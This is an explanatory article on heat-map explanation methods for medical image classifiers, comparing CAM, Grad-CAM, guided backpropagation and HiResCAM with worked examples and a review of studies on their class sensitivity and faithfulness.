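# Gradient-free class activation mapping, Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation as explanations of medical image classifiers

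## How heat maps explain an image classifier

A heat map, also called a saliency map, is an image-sized map of how much each part of a picture affected a classifier's output. In medical imaging, the classifier is usually a neural network that takes an X-ray or a scan and returns a probability for each of several findings. These probabilities come without an explanation, so researchers compute a heat map from the trained network afterwards and lay it over the image as a patch of warm colour. Different methods can produce different maps for the same image and diagnosis. Guided backpropagation works at the level of single pixels, while Grad-CAM works on a coarse grid deep inside the network. Score-CAM, Ablation-CAM and Eigen-CAM also work on a coarse grid, but they don't use the gradients that Grad-CAM is named after.

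In *CheXNet*, for example, Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues (2017) trained a 121-layer network on a public collection of 112,120 frontal chest X-rays from 30,805 patients. The network takes an X-ray shrunk to 224 × 224 pixels, and its fuller version gives a separate probability for each of 14 findings, including pneumonia, effusion (fluid around the lung), cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart) and pneumothorax (a collapsed lung). Software extracted the training labels from radiologists' reports. The labels record that a finding is present but not where it is, so whatever a heat map shows about location has to come from the network itself.

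### From pixels to a class score

Most of the computation in such a network is convolution. A convolution slides a small grid of learned numbers, called a filter, across its input. At each position, it multiplies the filter's numbers by the input values beneath them and adds up the products, so the result is large where the input resembles the filter's pattern. The results form another grid, called the filter's feature map or channel. Filters in later layers take the feature maps of earlier layers as input and respond to larger and more complicated structures.

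A convolution is usually followed by a ReLU (rectified linear unit), which computes max(x, 0), leaving positive numbers unchanged and setting negative ones to zero. Plain gradient maps and guided backpropagation differ only in how they treat the ReLUs.

Feature maps get smaller in deeper layers. In a network of CheXNet's design, the last feature maps have only 7 × 7 cells, so each cell corresponds to a square of 32 × 32 pixels in the X-ray, although its value depends on a much wider area. Global average pooling then replaces each map with the mean of its 49 values. This mean reflects how strongly a pattern appears but not where it appears.

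For each finding, the final layer multiplies these numbers by a separate set of learned weights and adds up the results. The sum is the class score, the network's raw output for that class. CheXNet turns each class score into a probability with a sigmoid, a function that maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. Networks that choose one class out of many use a softmax instead, which makes the probabilities of all the classes add up to 1.

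The gradient of a class score with respect to a pixel is the rate at which the score changes when that pixel gets slightly brighter and everything else stays the same. Backpropagation computes this rate for all pixels in one sweep, starting at the score and working backward through the layers with the chain rule of calculus. Training uses the same procedure to calculate how to adjust the weights.

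### Sending the score back to the pixels

The simplest heat map is just this gradient. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, defined the value of the map at pixel p as

$$M_p = \left|\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I_p}\right|$$

where $S_c$ is the score for class c and $I_p$ the brightness of the pixel. For colour images they took the largest value among the colour channels. Their justification starts from a linear classifier, where the score is a weighted sum of the pixels and the size of a pixel's weight is a natural measure of its importance. A deep network is far from linear, but close to any given image a linear function approximates it, and the gradient supplies that function's weights.

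A plain gradient map measures importance in a narrow sense, by marking the pixels where a small change would shift the score the most. A shadow in the lung could be the main reason for a high pneumonia score and still have a small gradient if the score has levelled off, so that making the shadow slightly denser would add little.

Simonyan and colleagues used the raw score because a softmax probability can also rise when the scores of other classes fall. The choice matters less for CheXNet because its pneumonia probability depends only on the pneumonia score. The gradients of the probability and the score therefore differ only by a positive factor that is the same for every pixel.

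Plain gradient maps tend to look like scattered dots. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, got much cleaner pictures by changing the backward pass at the ReLUs. Take one ReLU with input x, and let g be the signal that arrives from the layer above on the way back. Ordinary backpropagation passes g on if x was positive during the forward pass, and blocks it otherwise. The "deconvnet" of Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, ignores x and passes g on if g itself is positive. Guided backpropagation imposes both conditions:

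$$g_{\text{below}} = g \cdot \mathbf{1}[x>0] \cdot \mathbf{1}[g>0]$$

Here $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 when it fails. Some made-up numbers show what each rule lets through:

| ReLU input x | Signal from above g | Plain gradient | Deconvnet | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
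| −1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the row with x = 2 and g = −0.5, the unit was active and more activity would have lowered the score, so its activity is evidence against the class. The plain gradient keeps this evidence, while guided backpropagation discards it at every ReLU on the way back to the input. Springenberg and colleagues did this deliberately to see what excites a unit. They noted that the result is no longer a true gradient, so one can't read a value in the map as a rate of change of the pneumonia score. They built the method to visualise what the higher layers of a network had learned, rather than to explain a diagnosis, and judged it by how sharp the pictures looked.

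### Class activation maps

The other family of methods stops at the last feature maps and never goes down to the pixels. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, introduced class activation mapping, or CAM, for networks that end the way CheXNet does, with global average pooling followed by a single layer of weights. Let $A^k_{ij}$ be the value of feature map k in the cell at row i and column j, and $w^c_k$ the weight that connects this map to class c. The heat map is the weighted sum of the feature maps before pooling:

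$$M_c(i,j) = \sum_k w^c_k A^k_{ij}$$

Suppose a network had just two feature maps, with weights of 0.5 and −0.2 for pneumonia. A cell with the value 4 in the first map and 1 in the second gets 0.5 × 4 − 0.2 × 1 = 1.8. A cell with the values 0 and 3 gets −0.6, which counts against pneumonia.

Averaging and weighted summing can be done in either order. The network averages each map over its cells and then takes the weighted sum, while CAM takes the weighted sum in each cell first. The average of the 49 CAM values is therefore exactly the class score, apart from a constant (the bias) that doesn't depend on the image. The map shows how the score is split among the cells, but it doesn't show why a given cell responded as it did. Rajpurkar and colleagues used CAM for CheXNet's own heat maps, enlarging the small grid to the size of the X-ray and laying it on top.

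Many networks don't end this way and must be modified before CAM can be used. Zhou and colleagues had to remove layers from several standard networks, add global average pooling, and retrain them. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) reported in *Grad-CAM* that this conversion raised the share of images that VGG-16, a standard network, misclassified on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, from 30.4% to 33.4%.

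Their alternative leaves the network alone and gets the channel weights from gradients. First it computes the gradient of the class score with respect to every cell of every feature map in a chosen layer, normally the last convolutional one. Then it averages these gradients over the Z cells of each map, which gives one weight per channel:

$$\alpha^c_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

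It multiplies each map by its weight, adds the maps up, and applies a ReLU to the sum:

$$L_c = \text{ReLU}\left(\sum_k \alpha^c_k A^k\right)$$

Finally, Grad-CAM enlarges the result to the size of the image. Selvaraju and colleagues included the ReLU because they wanted only evidence in favour of the class, and because without it the maps sometimes highlighted other objects too. In the two-map example, the ReLU would blank out the cell with −0.6.

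For a network like CheXNet, Grad-CAM hardly differs from CAM. Such a network has only average pooling and one layer of weights between the feature maps and the score, so the gradient in every cell of map k is $w^c_k/Z$. The averaged gradients are therefore the CAM weights divided by the constant $Z$. Scaling the colours for display removes the effect of this constant, so Grad-CAM gives the CAM map with its negative cells set to zero. In networks with more layers above the feature maps, the gradient can vary from cell to cell, and averaging it discards information. This is one reason Grad-CAM has trouble covering a whole lesion.

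Grad-CAM maps are blurry, and guided backpropagation maps are sharp, so Selvaraju and colleagues also multiplied the two together, pixel by pixel, after enlarging the Grad-CAM map. They named the product Guided Grad-CAM:

$$G_c(p) = L_c^{\text{enlarged}}(p) \cdot B_c(p)$$

with $B_c$ the guided backpropagation map for class c. Because this is a product, a region that Grad-CAM leaves blank stays blank however much detail guided backpropagation finds there. The combination adds fine detail inside the Grad-CAM patch, but can't repair a patch that is in the wrong place.

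Gradient-free CAM methods still use a weighted sum of feature maps, but they calculate the weights without gradients. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (Eshghi, Saadatfar et al., 2026) describes several ways to do this. Score-CAM masks the image with each feature map and records the class score, while Ablation-CAM removes feature maps and measures the effect. Other methods, such as Eigen-CAM, decompose the maps mathematically.

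### How Grad-CAM became the usual choice

Researchers developed the main methods within about three years. The deconvnet and the plain gradient map date from late 2013, guided backpropagation from December 2014, CAM from December 2015 and Grad-CAM from 2016. The gradient-free variants came later, mostly as attempts to improve on Grad-CAM. All of these methods came from general computer vision, where researchers worked with photographs of dogs and household objects, and medical researchers adopted them with little change.

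Medical imaging researchers mostly adopted Grad-CAM. Ghauth and Kustiawan (2026), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for Cancer Classification in Medical Imaging*, found it in 34 of 46 cancer imaging studies. Score-CAM appeared in 6, Eigen-CAM and guided backpropagation in 2 each, and Ablation-CAM in 1. In dentistry, Grad-CAM accounts for 36 of the 76 uses of an explanation method recorded in the review *Explainable artificial intelligence in dental imaging*. It is also the most common method for three-dimensional scans, according to Bhati, Nahata and colleagues (2026) in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for 3D Medical Imaging*.

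Grad-CAM is popular mostly for practical reasons. A hospital or research group can apply it to a network it has already trained and validated, without altering the network. The computation takes one forward pass and part of a backward pass. Zeiler and Fergus had also tried covering one patch of the image after another and watching the score, but that method needs a new forward pass for every patch. Grad-CAM's output is a smooth blob that a doctor can quickly compare with a lesion, whereas guided backpropagation produces a fine pattern of edges. Ghauth and Kustiawan likewise attribute the method's popularity to its simplicity and intuitive pictures.

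None of this is evidence that the maps are right. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (Durak, Akinci D'Antonoli and colleagues, 2026) cites a systematic review of 490 deep-learning radiology studies published between 2016 and the start of 2021. Of these, 179 included an explanation method, and only one formally measured how good the explanation was.

### What a good heat map would have to do

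Part of the difficulty is that "good" can mean several things here, and a map can have one virtue without the others.

An explanation method is class-discriminative if its map changes with the chosen class and marks the evidence for that class. This is important for a classifier like CheXNet because one patient often has several findings. If someone has both an enlarged heart (cardiomegaly) and fluid at the base of the right lung (effusion), the cardiomegaly map should mark the heart and the effusion map should mark the fluid. A class-agnostic method, which doesn't use the chosen class in its calculation, would give the same map for both. Guided backpropagation starts from the chosen class score, but when Selvaraju and colleagues applied it to a photograph of a cat and a dog, the maps for "cat" and "dog" were nearly identical.

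Coverage is the share of the true class region that the map marks. One of CheXNet's published examples is a patient with pneumonia in two lobes, one in each lung. A map that marked only one of those lobes would have poor coverage, even though the diagnosis was correct. Simonyan and colleagues suspected from the start that a gradient map might mark only the most distinctive part of an object, so they used the photograph's colours to find the rest of it.

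Faithfulness is how well the map reflects what the model used, while plausibility is how well it agrees with what a human expert considers important. A clinician can judge plausibility by looking at the map, but judging faithfulness requires some comparison with the model's computation. Coverage can also conflict with faithfulness. If the network based its pneumonia score on one lobe and ignored the other, a faithful map should leave the second lobe dark, and the fault lies with the network.

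The clearest case of faithfulness without plausibility involves a piece of metal. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a network of CheXNet's design to recognise which of three hospital systems an X-ray came from. It correctly identified 22,050 of 22,062 test images from one of them, the NIH Clinical Center. Class activation maps for individual X-rays lit up a metal token in the corner of the picture, which technicians put there to mark left and right. (The token was far from the only clue. On average 36 of the 49 grid cells could each identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty, and the token stood out only after Zech and colleagues had subtracted the average over the cells.)

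This network identified hospitals rather than diseases. But 34.2% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai, another of the three hospitals, had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% of those from the NIH. Ranking the pooled test images by hospital alone would place a random pneumonia case above a random case without pneumonia about 86% of the time. A pneumonia classifier trained on the pooled images could therefore gain a lot by using the token. If one did, a faithful heat map of its pneumonia score would highlight a bit of metal outside the lungs. No radiologist would find that plausible, but the map would be very useful because it would expose a model that is likely to do worse at a hospital with different markers.

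The opposite failure is a map that looks plausible but doesn't show what the network relied on. Another of CheXNet's published heat maps comes from a patient with a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) and a chest tube, which drains the air to treat it. The radiologist who wrote the caption took the map to show the network detecting the abnormal lung. That may be correct, but Zech and colleagues point out that chest tubes are common among the pneumothorax cases in the NIH images used to train CheXNet, and a network may learn to detect the tube instead of the collapse. The map's grid cells are 32 pixels wide, so a warm patch on that side of the chest could look much the same either way. Durak and colleagues consider this the more worrying of the two failures because nobody can tell such a map from a faithful one by looking.

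## Why guided backpropagation gives nearly the same map for every class

A tiny network with made-up numbers shows why the maps look alike. Its input image has two pixels, with values 2 and 1. Four filters each take both pixels as input, and a ReLU follows each filter. The class scores A and B are weighted sums of the four ReLU outputs, and B's weights are A's with the signs reversed.

| Filter | Output for the image (2, 1) | Weight for class A | Weight for class B |
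|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 7 | +1 | −1 |
| (2, 3) | 7 | +1 | −1 |
| (1, 3) | 5 | −1 | +1 |
| (3, 2) | 8 | −1 | +1 |

All four outputs are positive, so every ReLU is active and the true gradient of a class score is the weighted sum of the filters. For class A the gradient is (3, 1) + (2, 3) − (1, 3) − (3, 2) = (1, −1), and for class B it is (−1, 1). Brightening the first pixel raises the score for A and lowers the score for B, and brightening the second does the reverse.

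Guided backpropagation drops every negative signal at the ReLUs. For class A, this removes the last two filters and leaves (3, 1) + (2, 3) = (5, 4). For class B, it removes the first two and leaves (1, 3) + (3, 2) = (4, 5). Cosine similarity measures how alike two maps are regardless of overall brightness, from −1 for opposite patterns to 1 for the same pattern. It is −1 for the two true gradients and 40/41, or about 0.98, for the two guided maps.

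Subtracting the guided map for B from the guided map for A gives (1, −1), which is A's true gradient. The class information is therefore in the difference between the evidence for the class and the evidence against it, and guided backpropagation computes only the evidence for it. The resulting map mostly shows what the active filters have in common. A filter is active only if it resembles the image to some degree, so a sum of active filters resembles the image too. The guided maps have cosine similarities of 0.98 and 0.91 with the image, compared with 0.32 for the true gradient of A.

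Unlike Eigen-CAM, guided backpropagation isn't strictly class-agnostic, because the class determines which filters enter the sum. But when many filters are active, changing the class may hardly change the map.

### Recovering the image from random filters

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) proved this for a simple random network in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*. Their three-layer network consists of the input, one convolutional layer with ReLUs, and a final layer that produces the class scores. They draw every weight at random from the same Gaussian distribution, centred on zero, so the network has learned nothing. If it has enough filters, guided backpropagation still returns approximately the input image for every class.

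The proof looks at one patch y of the image at a time. Let $w_i$ be filter i, and $v_{ic}$ the weight that connects the filter's output at this patch to class c. The patch then contributes

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max(v_{ic},0)\; w_i\; \mathbf{1}[w_i\cdot y>0]$$

to the guided map. The maximum comes from the backward condition, which drops negative signals, and the last factor from the forward condition, which drops filters that didn't respond to the patch.

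With a large number N of filters, the sum is close to N times its average. Because the two sets of weights are independent, this average is a product of two simpler ones. If σ is the standard deviation of the weights, max($v_{ic}$, 0) averages σ/√(2π), and this value is the same for every class. The other average is over the filters, counting those that didn't respond as zero. At right angles to y, the random filters point one way as often as the other, so they cancel out. Along y only the positive half is left, because the forward condition removed the rest. The product of the two averages is

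$$\frac{\sigma^2}{2\pi}\,\frac{y}{\lVert y\rVert}$$

This is a scaled copy of the patch, and the class c no longer appears in it. Adding up the overlapping patches rebuilds the image. (The last step assumes that all patches have the same length ‖y‖. Real patches don't, so the copy evens out some of the differences in brightness.)

Both conditions are necessary. A plain gradient map keeps the negative $v_{ic}$, which cancel the positive ones on average and leave only noise. The deconvnet keeps only positive signals, but it also includes the filters that didn't respond, so the filters cancel. It recovers the image only if the network has max-pooling, a layer that passes on the largest value in each small window. That value usually comes from a filter that responded, so max-pooling has much the same effect as the missing forward condition.

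The map also resembles the image because the network's connections are local. A good average takes more filters as the patch gets larger. For a 3 × 3 patch in three colours, about a thousand filters are enough to keep the error below 0.1. A hidden unit connected to every pixel of a 224 × 224 colour photograph has 150,528 weights, so a good average would take far more units. Nie and colleagues tested convolutional and fully connected networks with random weights on a photograph of a tabby cat. Guided backpropagation produced a recognisable cat in a convolutional network with 256 filters, but noise in a fully connected network with 4,096 hidden units. Even after they shrank the photograph to 64 × 64 pixels and raised the number of hidden units to 70,000, the fully connected network gave a worse result than a convolutional network with 64 filters.

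The sharpness of a guided map comes from the ReLU rule and the small filters, which are both present before training starts, so a sharp map is not evidence that the network has learned anything.

### From random to trained networks

A diagnostic network is deeper than this and has trained weights. Depth alone seems to change little. Nie and colleagues argue that in a deep random network, the backpropagated signal reaching the first layer is again roughly Gaussian with mean zero, so the same averaging applies. In VGG-16 with random weights, the guided map reproduced even fine details of the photograph.

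In a trained network, guided backpropagation recovers only part of the input image. Filters in the first layer typically become edge detectors, so smooth patches activate few of them and drop out of the map. Later layers filter out more, including much of the background. The guided maps of the trained VGG-16 looked very much like the output of a simple edge detector that subtracts each pixel's left neighbour from it, except that they left out some of the background. On a chest X-ray, the ribs and the border of the heart would probably show up strongly, whichever finding the map was meant to explain.

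This explains what the maps look like, but a partial copy could still differ from class to class. To show that it doesn't, Nie and colleagues examined VGG-16's first dense layer, in which each unit takes input from every cell of every feature map. They picked two units at random, plotted histograms of their weights, and found them nearly identical. From this they infer that all units in the layer send back about the same map. The class affects only how these maps are mixed, and any positive mixture of them would then give about the same map.

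That inference is weak. Two units can have identical histograms but have their large weights in quite different places, because a histogram doesn't record each weight's position. Two units are also a very small sample of the layer's 4,096.

Many medical networks have no dense layer before the output. CheXNet, for example, connects average pooling directly to the output layer. During backpropagation, the first guided ReLU drops the channels that lower a finding's score, so the channels left for cardiomegaly could be quite different from those left for effusion. Whether the two maps end up alike depends on the convolutional layers below, which the argument about the dense layer doesn't cover.

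ResNet-50, a 50-layer network with shortcut connections that skip some layers, ends the same way as CheXNet. In their supplement, Nie and colleagues ran it on the tabby photograph with random and with trained weights. They describe the results as very similar to those for VGG-16, apart from a grid-like texture that they tentatively attribute to the shortcuts. The evidence is one photograph, without measurements, but it suggests that the maps stay alike without the dense layer. If so, there must be another reason, perhaps just that the convolutional layers repeat the averaging many times.

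### Asking about a different class

Nie and colleagues directly tested whether the map changes with the class. For each of 10,000 ImageNet images, they picked two classes at random, computed a map for each, and measured the distance between the two maps. The average distance was much larger for plain gradients than for guided backpropagation or the deconvnet. In the trained network, guided backpropagation had the smallest average distance.

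A small distance between the maps for two classes is good evidence that a method barely distinguishes classes, but a large distance isn't evidence that it distinguishes them well. Plain gradient maps also differed strongly in a VGG-16 with random weights, which has learned nothing about any class and produces maps that are noise. The test also can't show whether a method would mark the right object for each class, because two classes chosen at random from ImageNet's thousand will rarely be in the picture.

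In another test, Nie and colleagues used VGG-16's own gradients to make tiny changes to a photograph of a panda until the network classified it as a busby, a tall fur hat. The plain gradient map changed a great deal, but the guided map stayed almost the same, as one would expect if it mostly copies the picture. This test also used a single image, and a noisy map could change as much as the plain gradient map did without locating any evidence for a hat.

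In another experiment, an early form of the randomisation tests that later became a standard check, VGG-16 had trained convolutional layers but random dense layers. The guided backpropagation map looked much the same as it did in the fully trained network. VGG-16 computes its final decision in the dense layers, so a map that hardly depends on them can't contain much information about the decision.

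### What crowd workers could tell from the maps

Selvaraju and colleagues tested the harder case, in which both classes are in the picture. They took photographs containing exactly two kinds of object from PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard image collection, and made maps for each kind using the networks VGG-16 and AlexNet. Then they showed the maps to 43 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and asked which of the two object categories was depicted. They used 90 combinations of image and category and collected nine ratings for each map.

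| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | 44.44% |
| Deconvnet | 53.33% |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 61.23% |

The wording of the question suggests that workers chose between the two categories in the photograph. Selvaraju and colleagues don't list the answer options in their text, but if there were only these two, a worker who guessed would be right 50% of the time. A map that ignores the class would also lead to 50%, because a worker who sees the same map twice and names the same object both times is right once and wrong once.

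Each method received 810 ratings, nine for each of 90 maps, but ratings of the same map aren't independent. If we count only the maps, the standard error is about 5 percentage points. Guided backpropagation's 44% is therefore compatible with guessing, which would give 50%, and 61% is about two standard errors above 50%.

The guided map alone didn't help the workers, so the improvement with Guided Grad-CAM must come from its Grad-CAM part. The improvement was modest, and workers still named the wrong object almost four times out of ten. The study didn't include plain Grad-CAM maps, which lack the fine detail, and workers might have done better or worse with them.

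Selvaraju and colleagues also tried the guided ReLU rule inside Grad-CAM, when computing the gradients for the channel weights. The map for "tiger cat" in their example image became less specific to the cat, which suggests that the rule itself makes maps less class-specific, even on a coarse grid. Yet when they drew boxes around the marked regions in ImageNet photographs, the share of wrong results fell slightly with the guided rule, from 59.65% to 59.14%. Most of these photographs show only one class of object, so a method can score well by marking whatever stands out, even if its map would be the same for another class.

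### Related rules that keep only positive signals

Guided backpropagation is one of several methods that change the backward pass. In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020) proved that some of the other methods must lose information about the class as the network gets deeper. Their theorem covers the z⁺ rule, which several methods use, including one version of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). The rule passes the class score back layer by layer, dividing each unit's share among its inputs in proportion to their positive contributions.

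Each backward step then amounts to multiplying by a matrix without negative entries, and multiplying many such matrices together makes their columns more and more alike. Take the matrix with columns (2, 1) and (1, 2), which have a cosine similarity of 0.8. Its square has columns (5, 4) and (4, 5), which happen to be the guided maps of the two-pixel example, with a similarity of 0.98. Its cube has columns (14, 13) and (13, 14), with a similarity of 0.997. In the limit, all columns are multiples of a single vector u, and mathematicians call such a matrix rank-1:

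$$C = u\,\gamma^{\top}, \qquad Cv = (\gamma^{\top}v)\,u$$

Here v is the signal that enters from the class score. For any v, the result is a multiple of u, and scaling the map for display removes the multiplier. The theorem requires that the matrices converge to a limit that has no column of zeros and no two columns at right angles. It describes an infinite product, but in a simulation with random non-negative matrices the sizes of VGG-16's layers, the product converged within seven multiplications, to within the computer's numerical precision.

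The theorem doesn't apply to guided backpropagation. The weights in its backward pass can be negative, and which signals it drops depends on the signals themselves, so there is no fixed matrix for each layer. Sixt and colleagues say guided backpropagation fails in a different way and cite the analysis by Nie and colleagues.

They did include it in their experiments, however. On 200 ImageNet images, they compared the map for the true class with the map for a random class using structural similarity, which equals 1 for identical images. Guided backpropagation was in a group of methods that scored very close to 1, while the other methods scored between 0.4 and 0.8. ResNet-50 gave the same grouping as VGG-16. That result is much better evidence than the single tabby photograph that guided maps hardly change in networks without VGG-16's dense layers. They did not test CheXNet's design, a DenseNet.

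An experiment with DeepLIFT shows that negative signals help prevent the backpropagated signals from converging. DeepLIFT explains how an image's score differs from that of a reference image, and it lets positive and negative contributions affect each other during the backward pass. Its signals stayed distinct, but when Sixt and colleagues separated the positive from the negative contributions, the signals converged to a single direction, as the theorem predicts.

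They suggest that in some medical uses it may not matter much if the map is nearly the same for every class. Their example is Alzheimer's disease, which affects the whole brain, so low-level local features may predict it and there is little conflicting evidence in a scan. This is plausible for a classifier that detects one diffuse disease, but the argument doesn't apply to a chest X-ray that shows both an enlarged heart and fluid around the lung.

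### Reading the map as information that got through

Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, take a more favourable view of these maps. They argue that a guided map represents the information from the input that the network used in its decision, rather than a score of how much each pixel mattered.

Zheng and colleagues extend the theorem of Nie and colleagues to a wider family of rules, which includes guided backpropagation, LRP with the z⁺ rule, and RectGrad. RectGrad multiplies the signal at each ReLU by the unit's activation and passes the signal on only if the product exceeds a threshold. The extended theorem requires the weights to be isotropic, meaning that no direction is more likely than another, but not necessarily Gaussian. To test this, Zheng and colleagues filled VGG-16 with three kinds of random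 weights and measured the cosine similarity between map and image. Weights spread evenly around a ring did about as well as Gaussian ones. Weights drawn evenly between −1 and 1 did significantly worse, because they fill a square, which makes directions towards its corners more likely.

After passing back through one layer, the signal is no longer independent of the activations below, so the averaging argument can't simply be repeated for the next layer. The second theorem addresses this gap. It shows that a signal already aligned with a layer's activations produces a map closer to the input than a random signal does, provided the weight vectors have equal length and are at right angles to each other. Random weights in a large network nearly satisfy these conditions. Trained weights satisfy them less well, and the maps of the trained VGG-16 were indeed less similar to the image than those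 of the random one. The trained network's maps kept the edges of a bird, for example, but lost the leaves and branches.

According to this theory, randomising the upper layers leaves the alignment intact, but setting most of their weights to zero should break it. In an experiment, doing so removed much of the maps' content. The maps therefore depend on the upper layers in some way, even if they hardly change when random weights replace the trained ones.

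Zheng and colleagues also fed guided maps back into a network as if they were images. They used an 18-layer ResNet trained to classify CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. For some images, the network's decision on the map was close to its decision on the original, and for others it shifted a lot. The network made more mistakes on the images whose decision shifted. This is some evidence that guided maps contain information relevant to the network's decisions, and an edge detector might not do as well.

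Their reading is reasonable if "used" means that the information passed through the filters. Such a map could show a developer that a network has stopped responding to the background, or that it responds to a chest tube. But it wouldn't show whether the tube counted for pneumothorax, against it, or towards some other finding. The subtraction is still missing under this theory, and Zheng and colleagues didn't directly test whether the maps distinguish classes.

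### Putting the class back in

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Class Activation Map Guided Backpropagation for Discriminative Explanations*, tried to restore class sensitivity using class activation maps. They started from RectGrad, which is stricter than guided backpropagation but also fails to distinguish between classes. On a photograph of a zebra and an African elephant, RectGrad marked the zebra for both classes. Yet removing the zebra raised VGG-16's elephant score from 17.2 to 20.6, which shows that the map had presented evidence against the elephant class as evidence for it.

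The method starts at the last convolutional layer, where it multiplies each activation by its gradient. The product is positive where a feature supports the class and negative where it counts against it. In each cell of the layer's grid, the method adds up the positive and negative products separately and compares the sizes of the two totals. It then uses RectGrad to make two pixel maps, one by propagating back from the cells where support is larger and one from the cells where opposition is larger. The final map keeps only the pixels where the supporting map is stronger than the opposing one.

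In the two-pixel example, the same comparison would be between (5, 4) and (4, 5). It would keep the first pixel for class A and the second for class B, which are the pixels where each class's true gradient is positive.

The new method's maps look right on photographs with several objects. For an image of a black swan and a goldfish, other methods tended to mark the swan's head even when the class was goldfish, while the new method marked the goldfish for that class and the swan's head for the swan class. However, these are selected examples, and Liu and colleagues didn't measure class discrimination across a set of images.

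Liu and colleagues measured how the predicted class's probability changes as pixels are added or deleted in order of their importance on the map, using 2,000 correctly classified ImageNet images. In the insertion test on VGG-16, where higher is better, their method scored 0.679, RectGrad 0.634 and guided backpropagation 0.622. On the larger ResNet-101, their method's lead over RectGrad was smaller, with scores of 0.804 and 0.800. In the deletion test on VGG-16, where lower is better, guided backpropagation did best of the three with 0.060, compared with 0.112 for their method and 0.121 for RectGrad. These scores reveal little about class discrimination because they concern only the class that the network predicted. Liu and colleagues note that guided backpropagation does well on some of them because it marks everything the network has detected, and most of that supports the top class.

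They also trained a ResNet-50 to diagnose glaucoma from retinal photographs. Glaucoma typically enlarges the optic cup, a hollow in the head of the optic nerve, and their map marked the nerve head, where a clinician would look. But because the model had only one disease to detect, this example can't show whether the map would have moved for a different diagnosis.

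## Why Grad-CAM can miss part of the class region

Grad-CAM takes negative gradients into account, so its map usually moves when the class changes. The most common criticism of it is that it marks only part of the class region. *Grad-CAM++* (Chattopadhay, Sarkar and colleagues, 2017) showed Grad-CAM maps that covered only part of a snake, and others that did poorly on pictures with several dogs. On a chest X-ray, the equivalent would be a map that marks only one of two patches of pneumonia. This can have several causes, and which ones apply depends largely on how the network computes the class score from its last feature maps.

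### One weight for a whole feature map

Grad-CAM multiplies every cell of a feature map by the same number, the average of the gradients over that map. This goes wrong when a feature counts for the diagnosis in one place and against it in another. Suppose the grid has only four cells, with a lesion in cells 1 to 3, and the network has two feature maps:

| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
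| Map A | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient for A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Map B | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Gradient for B | 0 | 1 | 1 | −3 |
| Grad-CAM before the ReLU | 4 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Each activation times its own gradient | 4 | 2 | 2 | −6 |

The weight of map A is 1. The weight of map B is (0 + 1 + 1 − 3)/4 = −0.25, because the strong negative gradient in cell 4 outweighs the positive gradients inside the lesion. Grad-CAM therefore treats all of map B as evidence against the class, and only cell 1 stays positive after the final ReLU. Multiplying the gradients and activations cell by cell instead gives (4, 2, 2, −6), with all three lesion cells positive.

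Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, proposed this cell-by-cell version:

$$H_c(i,j) = \sum_k \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\,A^k_{ij}$$

They proved that HiResCAM is exact if a single linear layer follows the last feature maps. Such a layer can have a separate weight for every cell of every map, so the class score is

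$$S_c = b_c + \sum_{i,j}\sum_k w^c_{kij}\,A^k_{ij}$$

The gradient with respect to an activation is then its weight, and the inner sum is the HiResCAM value of the cell. These values add up to the class score, apart from the bias $b_c$. If the two maps in the example fed such a layer, the score would be 4 + 2 + 2 − 6 = 2, plus the bias, and cells 2 and 3 would each contribute 2. Grad-CAM's four values add up to 2.5, which isn't a quantity the network computes.

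HiResCAM's guarantee doesn't extend to networks with several dense layers, such as VGG-16. HiResCAM still avoids averaging the gradients in these networks, but a gradient only describes the effect of small changes. Draelos and Carin knew of no gradient method with a comparable guarantee for every architecture.

Averaging is still a standard explanation for the gaps in Grad-CAM's maps. In *One Size Doesn't Fit All*, Sahar, Madni and colleagues (2026) say it produces coarse maps that miss small or low-contrast features.

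### Averaging can also mark too much

A third map added to the example has the value 3 in all four cells and the gradients (1, 0, 0, 0), so only its first cell affects the score. Grad-CAM gives the map a weight of 0.25 and adds 0.75 to every cell, including the healthy cell, while HiResCAM adds 3 to cell 1 and nothing elsewhere.

This seems to happen often. Draelos and Carin removed the pooling from a ResNet-34 and a DenseNet-121 so that Grad-CAM and HiResCAM would give different maps, then trained the networks on photographs from PASCAL VOC 2012. Crowd workers compared the ResNet's two maps for 250 pairs of image and class, without knowing which method had produced each map. They picked Grad-CAM's patch as the bigger one more often in 16 of the 20 object classes, and as the smoother or rounder one more often in all 20. For potted plants, they picked HiResCAM's patch as the bigger one 68%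 of the time. In one plant photograph, Grad-CAM's map suggested that the network had relied on the plant alone, but HiResCAM's map showed that other parts of the picture had also contributed.

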